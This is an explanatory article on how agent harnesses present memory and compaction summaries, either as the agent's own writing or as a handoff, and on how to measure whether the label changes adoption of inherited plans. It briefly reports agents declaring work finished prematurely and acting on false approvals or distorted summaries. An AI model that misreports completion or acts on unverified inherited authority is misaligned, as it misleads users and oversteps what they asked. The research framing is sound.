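# How Agent Harnesses Frame Inherited Memory as Self-Written or Externally Supplied

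## What a resumed agent inherits and how it is labelled

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading files or searching the web along the way. At each step, the model has only its training and the text it is given. When the work becomes too long for the model to read at once, or is paused and resumed later, the agent continues from text that an earlier run left behind. The developers of the surrounding software choose whether to present that text as the agent's own memory, as a handoff from another model, or as a record with no named author, and their choices differ. Whether the choice affects the model's behaviour is an empirical question. A model might check a plan labelled as another model's but carry out one labelled as its own without checking, or it might do the reverse. The label might also make no difference.

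### The harness and the context window

Engineers call the software around a language model the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and stores the state of the work. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses the word in much the same sense. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) follows the common convention that an agent is a language model together with its harness.

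*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness turns the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer with no tool request. When the user replies, the harness sends the model the whole exchange so far along with the new message.

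So the input only grows. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call, which covers both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, as Bolin points out, and the output of each call stays in the input. Long histories also cost money. *CTXAgent* (2026) identifies the text re-sent with every request as the dominant cost of a long session, and warns that useful information gets buried in that text well before the window overflows.

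A single turn's reasoning can fill the context window even when the conversation history fits. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports a test of 200 sessions with a window of about 49,000 tokens and no summarising. In 102 sessions, a single turn's reasoning used all the remaining space, while the conversation itself outgrew the window in only 2. Summarising the history reduced the 102 to 85, a modest gain that let some sessions continue when they would otherwise have run out of space partway through their reasoning.

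### Compaction, fresh sessions and handoffs

The usual remedy is compaction: the harness replaces a long history with a summary and the work goes on in the same window. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, set the procedure out formally. Let *I* be the system prompt and the task, and let *a* and *o* stand for the agent's actions and the observations that come back. Before step *t* the full context is

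*h*ₜ = (*I*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).

Once *h*ₜ reaches a set length, the harness adds an instruction to summarise, and the model writes a summary *m*ₜ. The harness then builds a shorter context,

*h̃*ₜ = (*I*, *m*ₜ, the last *k* actions and observations),

and the agent carries on from there. In their experiments *k* is 1, so apart from the task and a single recent step, the resumed agent has only the summary to go on. At the next compaction the model summarises a context that already contains the previous summary. Each round works on the output of the one before and can only discard more, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) observes, and the model has to write the summary before anyone knows what the next question will be.

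Harnesses differ in what they give a resumed agent besides the summary. The harness Chu (2026) built for the experiments in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* does not repeat even the user's original request, so the resumed agent knows its task only through the summary. In the system described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the coordinating agent gets back its task list and an account of the helper agents and computations still running after compaction, and durable knowledge is kept in a separate archive. These differences matter because an agent that can still see the request or look up the old record can check an inherited note against it.

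A fresh session begins with an empty conversation. The agent sees material from the earlier run only if the harness loads it or the agent opens a file that contains it. A handoff passes unfinished work to a successor that the harness presents as a different agent.

Compaction and a fresh session are things that happen to the context window, while "handoff" describes how the harness presents the successor, so a handoff can be combined with either. Jiang and colleagues use compaction, and the same model writes and reads the summary. Yet they prompt it for a summary "for another agent" and wrap the result in text that attributes it to another agent that started on the problem. In Chu, the summary is labelled as the reader's own writing from before a context reset, although Chu calls such texts "handoff summaries". In practice, developers let the agent edit its own memory, insert a summary for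 it after compaction, or pass the work to a nominally different agent, and they can use almost any label with each method.

### Message roles

Current chat models take their input as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The four basic roles are system, for standing instructions from whoever runs the service or application; user, for requests; assistant, for the model's own earlier replies; and tool, for the output of programs. OpenAI splits the system role in two, keeping "system" for itself and giving "developer" to the companies that build on its models.

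A message's role is not a fully reliable sign of who wrote it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines the role as the source of a message, but adds that the application always sets it, never the model. Developers may send "assistant" messages that no model generated. The user role is also a catch-all for data. According to Bolin, the Codex harness inserts a user message, which no user typed, giving the working directory and the type of command shell. A summary of the agent's own work can also be sent as a user message, as it is in Jiang and colleagues' design.

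### One note, four presentations

Suppose that an agent is repairing a website on which some users cannot stay logged in. Its run ends before the work is done, and it leaves three lines:

> Suspected cause: the session expiry is stored in local time, not UTC.
> Planned fix: convert the expiry to UTC in session.py.
> Tests: not yet run.

A harness could put this in front of the resumed agent in at least four ways.

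| Presentation | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| First-person memory | "I suspect the session expiry is stored in local time, not UTC. I plan to convert it to UTC in session.py. I have not run the tests yet." |
| "You wrote this earlier" | "You wrote this earlier," followed by the three lines unchanged |
| Another model's handoff | "Another model worked on this task and left this handoff," followed by the three lines unchanged |
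| Unsigned log | The three lines alone |

The facts and the state of the code are the same in every row. The rows differ in their authorship cues, meaning anything in the input that suggests who wrote the text. The most obvious cue is the stated author, which is the only one that changes between the "you wrote this" version and the other model's handoff. Grammatical person is a separate cue. "I suspect" can suggest that the reading model wrote the sentence, but under the heading "another model left this", the "I" refers to the other model. Rewriting a note in the first person also changes its wording, so the first-person memory is poorly suited to a strict comparison with the unsigned log.

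The message role is also a cue. The three lines appear as something the model has already produced in this conversation if they are in an assistant message, and as outside input if they are in a user message. Another cue is the access route, meaning whether the note is already in the context when the agent resumes or the agent has to open a file to find it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) makes this distinction between summaries kept in the active context and material that the harness moves to storage, leaving only a handle for retrieving it. Route and role tend to change together because a note that the agent opens from disk normally arrives as tool output. An experimenter who moves the login note from the prompt into a file has therefore probably changed both cues.

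The last cue is style. On-policy text, meaning text the model generated itself, has the model's own habits of phrasing and layout, whatever the label above it. A harness can easily change the label, but removing the style requires rewriting the note. In the RECAP design the two cues conflict, because the label names another agent but the model reading the text wrote it. The label doesn't establish whether a model relies on the label, the style, or neither.

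### Authorship, authority and instructions about status

Who wrote a text does not determine whether the reader must obey it. If the user has asked the agent to apply the fix in the note, the fix has the user's authority, no matter which model thought of it. Without such a request, the planned fix is only a proposal, even if the agent wrote it.

OpenAI makes the separation explicit by ranking instructions. Its 2025 Spec puts system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, while assistant messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority of their own. An inherited note's authority therefore depends on where it appears and whether it is quoted, even though the same model wrote it. The line "convert the expiry to UTC in session.py" has no force as an instruction in an assistant message. It would count as a user's instruction if pasted into a user message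 as plain text, but not if pasted there as a quotation.

OpenAI has since revised the document and presented the October 29, 2026 version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The ranking appears to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The new version adds a section on memories and context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, a model should keep what the user said apart from what the model inferred, and preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Suppose the login note included the line "the user prefers small changes", and the earlier run had only guessed this. A user's request for a full rewrite should then override the guess.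 These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully match the document.

A harness can also set how much authority a note has without saying who wrote it. *AION* (2026), which describes a harness for analysing time series, specifies that a compacted snapshot cannot override the source files or the conclusions of a reviewing agent. That rule would work whether the same agent or a different one wrote the snapshot.

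Instructions about the note's status, such as "continue" or "verify this first", tell the agent what to do with it and can follow any label. They are also the easiest part of the framing to overlook. Jiang and colleagues add a request to build on the work already done and avoid duplicating it, and Chu follows the summary with an instruction to continue the task. If an agent in one of these designs goes straight on with an inherited plan, the cause may just as well be the instruction as the label.

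### Defining the framing effect

To isolate the name, call it a self frame when the harness presents a text as the agent's own writing, and an other frame when it presents the same text as someone else's. Adoption means acting on the inherited plan. The framing effect is then

**framing effect = P(adopt given self frame) − P(adopt given other frame),**

with the text, the task and the workspace held fixed. It runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that agents follow a plan more often when it appears to be theirs.

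In the login example, the agent adopts the plan if it edits session.py to convert the expiry to UTC. Recalling the plan does not count, nor does praising it and then repairing something else. If the suspected cause is right, an agent that checks everything and an agent that checks nothing will both make the same edit, so the measured effect will be close to zero however differently they behaved. A useful test therefore includes notes whose suspected cause is wrong, or records whether the agent looked for evidence before it edited.

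An invented example shows how the number of runs affects such a test. Suppose that the agent makes the planned edit in 14 of 20 runs under "you wrote this earlier" and in 9 of 20 under "another model left this handoff". The estimated difference is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25, but the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.55, so 20 runs per frame cannot rule out that the label has no effect. With the same proportions in 100 runs each, the interval narrows to roughly 0.12 to 0.38.

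The unsigned log is also worth running, because an effect of 0.25 could arise in two ways that call for different remedies. "You wrote this" could make agents less careful, or "another model" could make them warier. If the unsigned version led to adoption in 45% of runs, the self frame would account for the whole difference.

The hard part of a framing experiment is holding everything else fixed. The replay method in Chu's study is a good model. It restores the workspace to its exact state at the moment of compaction, reruns the resumed agent four times per condition with the same random seeds, and changes only what the agent receives. Chu used it to edit sentences about permissions, not the author's name, so the results do not measure framing. In one set of 60 runs, removing a false approval from the summaries raised the number in which the agent asked for confirmation from 15 to 37, but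 a control edit to unrelated sentences also raised it, to 23. Part of any measured effect can come from editing the text at all, so a framing experiment also needs a control label, such as "this note is from earlier".

Comparing the two published harnesses would not isolate the effect of the frame. One presents the note as the agent's own and the other presents it as someone else's, but they also differ in the models, the tasks, the instruction that follows the note, and whether the agent can still see the original request.

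## Memory the agent edits itself in MemGPT, Letta and progress files

Some harnesses let the agent write its own inherited notes by calling a function or saving a file while it works. The label "your memory" is accurate for notes the agent wrote, but developers, users and background programs can often write to the same place, and the stored text seldom records who wrote which line.

### MemGPT

*MemGPT* (Packer, Fang et al., 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems. A computer can run programs that need more memory than it physically has because the operating system moves data between fast memory and the disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and a database as the disk, and the model calls functions to move text between them. Context windows were small in 2023, and Packer and colleagues estimated that the original GPT-4 could fit about 140 short chat messages in its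 window of roughly 8,000 tokens.

In the February 2024 revision, Packer, Wooders and colleagues divide the model's input into three parts. The first is the system instructions, which explain the kinds of memory and how to call the functions. The agent cannot change them. The second is the working context, a block of free text with a fixed maximum size, meant for key facts about the user and the persona the agent is playing. The agent can change this block only through function calls. The third is a queue of recent messages, which holds the conversation, alerts from the harness, and the inputs and outputs of function calls.

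The harness tracks the total length of the input. Once it passes a set share of the window, for example 70%, the harness adds a "memory pressure" alert to the queue as a system message. With a window of 8,192 tokens, that happens at about 5,700. The 2023 version of the alert warns that the conversation history will soon be trimmed and asks the agent to "save any important information from the conversation to your memory before it is removed". The word "your" presents the store as the agent's own before the agent has written anything there.

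The agent responds by calling a function. In one published example conversation, a user mentions a boyfriend, and the agent appends "Boyfriend named James" to the working context. When the user later reports a breakup, the agent calls the replace function to change the line to "Ex-boyfriend named James". The agent can also save information without waiting for an alert. In another example, it saves a user's birthday and favourite cake as soon as the user mentions them.

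Nothing in these notes shows who wrote them, and most have no grammatical subject. One that does is more confusing, because its "I" refers to the user. After a user corrects the agent about films, the agent replaces "I watch horror movies" with "I like romantic comedies". A model that took the "I" as a sign that it had written the note would be right, but it would mistake the user's tastes for its own.

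The functions don't record who wrote the text or when, either. In code that Letta, the company behind MemGPT's successor, published for these agents in 2024, the append function adds only a line break and the new text. The replace function swaps one exact string for another, and an empty replacement deletes the old text.

If the agent ignores the alert or saves only some of what matters, the input eventually fills the window. The harness then removes a batch of messages from the queue, for example half a window's worth. It produces a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages, and puts it at the front of the queue as a system message. The agent inherits this summary without having chosen to write it, even though the design is built around self-editing.

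Under OpenAI's 2025 ranking of message roles, a user's passing remark could gain authority when it is summarized in a system message. MemGPT predates that ranking, and Packer and colleagues did not test how a message's role affects the model.

In the login repair from the previous section, the two kinds of text could disagree. Just before the queue is trimmed, the agent might append "session expiry is stored in local time" to its working context, leaving out the word "suspected", while the harness's summary might keep it. The resumed agent would then read its own note stating the bug as fact and the harness's summary calling it suspected, with nothing to show which was written more carefully.

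A MemGPT agent could check its own notes against the old messages. MemGPT keeps everything the agent has processed in a database called recall storage and never deletes it. A second database, archival storage, holds longer texts that the agent saves or a user uploads. The agent searches both with function calls, and the results come back a page at a time. In one example, a search for "six flags" returns three of the user's old messages, each with its date. The working context has no dates or original wording, so the agent would have to search recall storage to check a note.

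Packer and colleagues tested how much this access helps by asking agents questions that could only be answered from one of five earlier conversations. The comparison agents saw a lossy summary of those conversations, while MemGPT could search the full text. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly with the summary and 92.5% with MemGPT, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 38.7% to 66.9%. The gain comes from being able to read the record. The two conditions differed in both the available text and the way of reaching it, so the result can't show whether calling a memory "yours" changes how an agent uses it.

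An agent may not look something up even when it can. On a separate document-search test, Packer and colleagues noticed that MemGPT often stopped paging through the results before reaching the end.

### Letta's memory blocks

*Letta*, an independent review of the Letta platform's code, reports that the platform still has MemGPT's three tiers: blocks of core memory in the system prompt, a searchable conversation history and an archival store. Only the blocks are always visible to a resumed agent. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* defines each block by a label, a description of its purpose, a value (the text itself) and a character limit, which is 5,000 in the main example. A developer can also set a read-only flag to stop the agent from changing the value. Letta suggests this for material such as company policies, which many agents may need to read but none should rewrite.

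The harness places the blocks at the start of the prompt, each wrapped in tags that carry its label. Letta calls each block's description the main information the agent uses to decide how to read and write that block, and provides default descriptions for the two most common labels, "human" and "persona". The human block is for facts about the user, and Letta's example is in the third person: the user's name is Alice, and Alice prefers concise answers.

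The persona block's default description uses the second person ("stores details about your current persona, guiding how you behave and respond"), while the value below it uses the first person ("I am a helpful assistant named Sam."). A model could reasonably read the text as a memory, because it is written as the agent's own account of itself, or as an instruction, because the description presents it as a guide to behavior.

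The persona is often an instruction from the developer. In Letta's sample code, the developer supplies the persona "My name is Sam, the all-knowing sentient AI" in the same call that creates the agent. The agent hasn't run yet, so it can't have written or remembered anything. An older Letta example, "I am docbot and must answer user questions," is more openly a job description and would be an ordinary system prompt if it were written in the second person.

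A developer can also change a block later, from outside the conversation. Setting a new value through the API replaces the whole text, and if two processes write at about the same time, the later write overwrites the earlier one. Letta recommends direct edits for keeping agents up to date, for instance by having a script copy a text file into a block. Several agents can also share a block, so a line in one agent's memory may come from another agent. In the prompt as Letta prints it, the only metadata beside each value is its current character count and the limit, so an agent that reads a changed persona can't tell from the metadata that someone else made the change.

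Developers could easily fix this, because Letta lets them customise the template that turns stored blocks into prompt text. They could add a line such as "last edited by the developer on 3 May". This would also make the framing effect simple to measure, since an experimenter could change the editor's name while keeping the block's value the same.

### From blocks to files, and the sleeptime agent

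Letta has since moved this memory into files. Letta's *MemFS* describes a folder of text files tracked with git, which keeps a history of every saved change. Letta's current documentation says that all its agents use MemFS, though an earlier edition said that agents on Docker servers (self-hosted installations) still used the "legacy" block system. Memory labels become file names, so a memory labelled "persona" becomes persona.md. The harness loads the files at the top level of the folder into the system prompt on every turn. Files in deeper folders stay out of the prompt until the agent opens them.

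The persona file is now in the first person throughout. Its description reads "Who I am, what I value, and how I approach working with people", whereas the older default addressed the model as "you". The sample text includes "I remember durable preferences and improve with use", so a new agent would read that it remembers things before it has any memories.

With Git's history, an agent with ordinary file tools could trace a sentence back to the change that introduced it. But the sample file that goes into the prompt has only a name, a description and the text, so the agent would have to suspect a line before it checked where the line came from.

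Letta also offers a sleeptime agent, a second agent that runs in the background. Letta says it shares the main agent's memory and can change it without waiting for the main agent to pause. When a developer turns on one setting, the harness creates both agents. In an example from Letta (2025), the sleeptime agent reads a long document and adds the important findings to the main agent's memory as it goes. The main agent can read that memory at any time, even before the sleeptime agent has finished.

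In a setup that Ezra describes on Letta's forum as a "subconscious channel", the sleeptime agent searches the archive for related memories without a request from the main agent and copies them into a block that the main agent reads. The sample configuration runs the sleeptime agent after every five messages.

Each sleeptime agent in Letta has its own persona block. According to the forum post *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, the default text begins "I am an expert conversation memory agent". The post also includes a replacement written by the poster's own agent, which begins "I am a sleep-time memory management agent operating in the background." Both texts use the first person, so the grammar doesn't show that Letta wrote the first and an agent wrote the second.

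Current versions of Letta call the background process dreaming. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes helper agents that review recent conversations, pick out useful lessons and update the files. The user chooses whether this happens after a set number of steps or whenever the harness compacts the context. An optional setting has the main agent review and revise the proposed updates in a second background conversation. This uses extra tokens but brings the result closer to something the agent wrote itself. The setting does not ask the user to approve anything, though users can open persona.md in the web app and edit it directly.

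Suppose the login agent saves its three lines, and overnight a background helper shortens "Suspected cause" to "Cause". The next morning, the main agent finds the new wording in its own memory, under its name. If it then edits session.py without checking, the reason might be the self frame, the missing word, or both.

Letta encourages the agent to think of the memory files as its own. A memory guide for its coding agent, in the copy that SkillsMP hosts, advises the agent to lay out links so that "your future self can efficiently navigate to deeper context". This applies the self frame when the agent writes a note, which could affect what it includes. For example, it might leave out background it expects a "future self" to know already. A study that changed the label only when the agent reads the note would not measure this effect.

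Anthropic introduced a similar background process, called dreaming, in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled review of past sessions and stored memories that extracts patterns and curates the memories for later use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that users choose whether the agent may update its memory automatically.

### Anthropic's memory tool

A simpler design gives the agent a folder for its own notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude models commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory called /memories. The model requests each operation, and the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer controls and returns the result.

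When a developer turns on the memory tool, Anthropic's API adds a short instruction to the system prompt that includes the line: "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE." Claude is also told to look there for earlier progress and to record its own progress as it works, with the explanation "Your context window might be reset at any moment."

The instruction specifies whose directory it is but not who made the earlier progress. Claude must read the notes first, but the instruction doesn't cover how to use them afterwards or whether to check that they are still correct.

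The notes themselves arrive as tool output. If the login agent had saved its three lines in a file, the resumed agent would see a heading with the file's path, followed by the numbered lines. In the previous section's terms, this is an unsigned log in a folder labelled as the agent's own. The system prompt frames the notes as the agent's own, but they arrive in the same message role and by the same access route as any other file.

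In Anthropic's own example, Claude describes the same text first as its own memory and then, two steps later, as the user's document. A user wants help with a customer service ticket, and Claude says it will check "my memory". The directory contains a file of customer service guidelines, and after reading it, Claude offers to help "based on your customer service guidelines". The example is scripted, so it isn't evidence of how models behave. The second description is plausible, though, because guidelines of that kind would normally come from the business, and an application can put any text in the folder.

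The application can also change the text around the notes. Anthropic recommends a standard format for the results, but points out that Claude reads whatever text the application sends back. A developer could add "you wrote this on Tuesday" or "another session wrote this" above the first line without changing the stored file.

For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic suggests a more deliberate arrangement, in which the first session sets up a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session starts by reading them, which restores the state of the project without "retracing earlier decisions", and updates the log before it ends. A session should mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end. If it follows this rule, the next session can rely on the log.

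On an internal test of searching for information, Anthropic reported a 39% gain over the baseline from combining the memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window. Context editing alone gave 29%. The difference suggests that keeping notes helps, at least on that test. As with MemGPT, though, the test compared agents with and without a store of notes and did not vary how the store was labeled.

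### Progress files and the engineers on shift

The progress log comes from an earlier experiment. In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), Anthropic compares the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Two failures kept recurring when its engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop and asked it to build a complete web application. Sometimes the agent attempted everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. At other times, a later session saw that much of the work was finished and declared the job done.

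In Anthropic's solution, an "initializer agent" runs the first session. It writes a start-up script, a list of features and a file named claude-progress.txt, and saves a first version of the code in git. For a copy of Anthropic's own chat website, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. In every later session, a "coding agent" works on the project a little at a time and leaves a structured update for the next session. The two agents differ mainly in their prompts, because Anthropic gives the model one set of instructions for the first context window and another for later ones.

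The word "agent" also affects whether a memory is framed as self-written. Anthropic describes the progress file as a log of "what agents have done", while the memory tool uses the phrase "your memory directory". Both hold notes that one Claude session leaves for another, and a developer could use the same model and the same text in each. Yet the progress file's author is described as one of several agents, while the memory directory's author is presumably the reader.

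Anthropic isn't consistent either about whether the same agent continues after compaction, even though it builds the harness. In the 2025 post, it complains that compaction doesn't always pass clear instructions to "the next agent". In a later post on building long-running applications, it says "the same agent" keeps going after compaction, while a context reset starts "a fresh agent" with a handoff from the previous one. These descriptions are for human readers, so they don't establish what the model saw.

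The later post reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, but starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff did. The result could be read as evidence that models work better when they treat the past as someone else's.

The result doesn't support that conclusion. A reset empties the context window, which is the most obvious remedy for an agent that acts as if it is running out of space. It also replaces a summary with a structured document. Either change could explain the improvement, regardless of who the handoff was attributed to. The benefit also depended on the model. Opus 4.5 had largely stopped acting as if it were running out of space, and Anthropic's engineer dropped the resets and returned to one continuous session with automatic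 compaction.

The same post describes agents that inherit plans from other agents. A planner turns a short request into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests it, and they communicate through files. The engineer told the planner to avoid detailed technical choices, for fear that a mistake there would "cascade into the downstream implementation". This assumes that the generator would, at least sometimes, follow a bad plan from another agent. The assumption is a designer's judgement, and the post reports no test of it, but it gives some reason to doubt that telling an agent its memory came from elsewhere is enough to make it careful.

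Other developers have written the caution into the prompt. Swanson (2026), in *coding_prompt.template.md*, uses the same progress file and start-up script as Anthropic's harness. Swanson tells the agent that "you have no memory of previous sessions", then has it read the project specification, the progress notes and the titles of the last 20 saved changes. Before starting anything new, the agent must test one or two features that an earlier session marked as working, because "the previous session may have introduced bugs". If a test fails, the agent marks the feature as failing again and fixes it first.

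The phrase "the previous session" falls somewhere between the self frame and the other frame because it refers to a stretch of work without indicating whether the reader did it. Swanson's prompt shows that a developer can ask for scrutiny without specifying who did the work.

However, the agent checks only some of what it inherits. Swanson has it test the finished features, but it gets its next task from a function that returns the top item on the list, and the prompt's instruction for that is "Trust it." The agent therefore has a fair chance of finding an error in the code, but not an error in the plan, such as a feature that nobody needs. In the login example, a resumed agent would find that users still can't stay logged in, but it would have little reason to question whether time zones were the cause.

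Git could in principle show who did what, since each commit records an author. But the command in Swanson's prompt prints the short form of the history, which shows only an identifier and a title for each commit. An agent using that command would not see that the commit that added the template to Swanson's own repository lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as co-author.

### MEMORY.md beside CLAUDE.md

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps two sets of notes, separated by author. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* tells users that CLAUDE.md holds instructions that "you write" and that auto memory holds notes Claude saves "for itself", such as build commands and debugging insights. MEMORY.md indexes Claude's notes. Auto memory is on by default, and Claude decides what to save.

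CLAUDE.md and MEMORY.md both load when a session starts. The harness loads CLAUDE.md in full and sends it as a user message after the system prompt. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. Claude moves longer notes into separate files and opens them with its ordinary file tools when it needs them. The login note might therefore reach the resumed agent in the opening context or as tool output, depending on how long MEMORY.md had become.

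The division by author is not strict. A user can run a command that makes Claude analyse the project and write the first CLAUDE.md, or ask Claude to "add this to CLAUDE.md". The auto memory files are plain text that users can edit or delete at any time, and Claude saves things there by default when asked to remember them. If a user says "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves the user's rule among its own notes. How this affects the rule's authority is a separate problem, which comes up again with notes that turn a single request into a standing policy.

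The file name is a fairly reliable guide to who usually writes in the file, but much less reliable for any particular line. If someone signed a paragraph of CLAUDE.md in a block comment, their colleagues could see the signature but Claude couldn't, because Claude Code strips out block comments before the text reaches the model.

Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and auto memory "as context, not enforced configuration", so a user who needs a guarantee has to set up a separate program that blocks the action. Anthropic recommends CLAUDE.md for guiding behaviour and auto memory for things Claude has learned. It is reasonable to expect a model to follow a line in CLAUDE.md more readily than the same line in auto memory, because the file name, the usual author and the usual content all favour CLAUDE.md. A fair test would therefore have to move an identical sentence from one file to the other.

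The table compares these designs. Where the last column has nothing about trust or checking, the maker's instructions cover only storing and finding the text.

| Text | Who writes it | Grammatical person | Where it appears | Who else can edit it | Trust it or check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT working context | The agent, through function calls | Usually none; "I" can mean the user | Fixed block in the prompt | Nobody during a run | Neither; save facts here |
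| MemGPT summary of removed messages | The harness | Not fixed | System message at the head of the queue | Nobody; the harness replaces it each time | Neither; older messages remain searchable |
| Letta persona block or persona.md | Often the developer first, then the agent | First person | System prompt, on every turn | Developers, users, background agents | Trust: it guides behaviour |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Claude | Not fixed | Tool output, once Claude opens the file | Whoever controls the application's storage | Read it first; no request to check |
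| claude-progress.txt | Each session in turn | Not fixed | A file that the next session opens | Anyone with access to the project | Anthropic: read it to catch up. Swanson: also test earlier features |
| MEMORY.md | Claude | Not fixed | Start of each session, up to the size limit | Users | Context, with no guarantee that Claude follows it |
| CLAUDE.md | Users and their organisations | Mostly commands | User message after the system prompt | Claude, on request | Instructions to follow, but not enforced |

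## Summaries the harness inserts after compaction

In the designs above, the agent mostly chooses what to save. With compaction, the harness decides when the model must summarise and how to introduce the result. Both the request for a summary and the wrapper, the fixed text around the summary when the resumed agent reads it, can contain authorship cues. The request may specify whether the model is writing for itself or for someone else, and the wrapper may name an author, but these cues sometimes conflict.

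### One compaction from start to finish

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) is a tutorial that shows a complete run in which a Claude model works through five customer support tickets. For each ticket, the model classifies the problem, searches a help database, sets a priority, picks a team, drafts a reply and marks the ticket complete. Navid set the compaction trigger at 5,000 tokens, far lower than most real applications would use, so that compaction would happen early. Anthropic has since updated the tutorial for its September 2026 interface.

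The seventh call reaches 5,026 tokens, which is over the limit. The harness first runs the tools the model has just requested, because Anthropic's API cannot compact a conversation that ends with an unanswered tool call. It then sends the same model the whole conversation, with the same system prompt and tools, and asks for a summary. The model writes about 750 tokens, restating the task, listing the two finished tickets and their outcomes, noting some quirks of the tools, and giving the next step, fetching ticket 3. The harness replaces all 15 messages, including the user's original request, with the summary.

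The next call has only 2,087 tokens of input. The model replies with 30 tokens, the same length as the reply that fetched the first ticket, and then works on ticket 3. Compaction cut the job's total from 113,507 tokens to 75,083.

Most of the summary has no grammatical subject. The only "I" is in a note about shipping tickets ("I searched the nearest available category"). The second summary, which the model writes two tickets later, omits both that "I" and the first customer's tracking number. Both summaries also list a closing report as a final step, though the user never asked for one. This did no harm, since Claude also wrote a closing report in the run without compaction. But a resumed agent that no longer has the request can't tell which steps came from the user.

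The second compaction happens just after the model fetches ticket 5, so the summary includes a plan for work the model has not begun. The plan is to treat the ticket as an account problem, send it to the account team, and set the priority to medium or high. The resumed agent does all of this and chooses high. This counts as adoption, but it is weak evidence that the plan influenced the agent, which would probably have sent a locked-out customer's ticket to the account team anyway.

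Mistakes in a summary tend to affect what the agent does quickly. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps passed before an error in a summary changed the agent's behavior. On web research tasks, 97% of errors first did so at the next step. On software repairs, 60% did, and 88% did within three steps. About 90% of the failures were omissions. In one case, an agent had three candidates for an answer, the summary left out the right one, and the resumed agent never went back to it. Less often, a summary changed information instead of omitting it. One agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file inherited an instruction to remove them everywhere, and it broke the code.

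The share of omissions limits how much any label could help. Reading "another model wrote this" might make an agent doubt a false statement, but it wouldn't tell the agent what the summary left out. To find that, the agent would have to return to the files or the old transcript, and some harnesses don't give it access to the transcript.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to check the summary rather than rely on the reader to doubt it. Their harness lets the agent continue with its full history while a model writes the summary. A judge model then checks the summary against the steps the agent has just taken, and the harness repairs the summary if it is missing something those steps relied on. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points.

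### How Codex, Claude and OpenCode word it

OpenAI's Codex most plainly presents the summary as externally supplied. Its automatic compaction dates from 12 September 2025, according to a developer's note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the code. When the context grew too large, the harness stopped the model and added a user message asking for a summary. It then started a new conversation containing only a "bridge" made of the user's earlier messages and the summary.

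badlogic (2025), in *Context Compaction Research*, copied out the prompts of several coding agents on 2 December. By then, Codex was asking for a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". It kept up to 20,000 tokens of recent user messages and introduced the summary with the words "Another language model started to solve this problem". The wrapper goes on to tell the reader to build on the earlier work and avoid duplicating it. The harness sends wrapper and summary together as a user message, as *Codex CLI Context Management Research* describes. The resumed agent therefore reads the user's requests in the user's own words and then, in the same message role, a text supposedly written by a different model.

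The same model usually wrote the summary, but the label crediting another model can be true because Codex users can switch models mid-conversation, which Bolin mentions for its effect on costs. After a switch, "You wrote this" would be false. OpenAI's developers may have had such switches in mind, or they may have wanted a summary complete enough for a reader who knows nothing about the task.

What happens after compaction also depends on what triggered it. *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, a Chinese analysis of the source code, explains that after an automatic compaction the harness restores the initial context, such as the tool definitions, and the model continues the same turn. If the user typed the compaction command, the turn ends. An automatic summary can therefore influence the model's next action before anyone can read it.

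Anthropic's API frames the transcript as the model's own work when requesting a summary. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, as it stood in May 2026, the default prompt opens with "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above", followed by a request for a summary "so you can continue to make progress" in a later context. Compaction starts at 150,000 tokens by default, and developers can set a different threshold of at least 50,000. The summary comes back as a readable block at the start of an assistant message, and the API ignores everything before it. Anthropic describes no wrapper around the summary, but the assistant role still suggests that the model wrote it.

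In September 2026 Anthropic added compaction on demand, the method used in Navid's run. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends it wherever it is available. The developer's program controls when compaction happens and can keep the latest turns word for word, so the summary covers only the older ones.

Navid also includes a version for developers who want to write the summarising step themselves. Its summary request describes the reader as "you (or another instance of yourself)". The program then sends the summary back as a user message with no introduction. The printed example describes "the user" as a learner and lists offers the assistant has made. A model would attribute this text to the user if it relied on the message role, but not if it relied on the content. The next section covers which of these cues models use.

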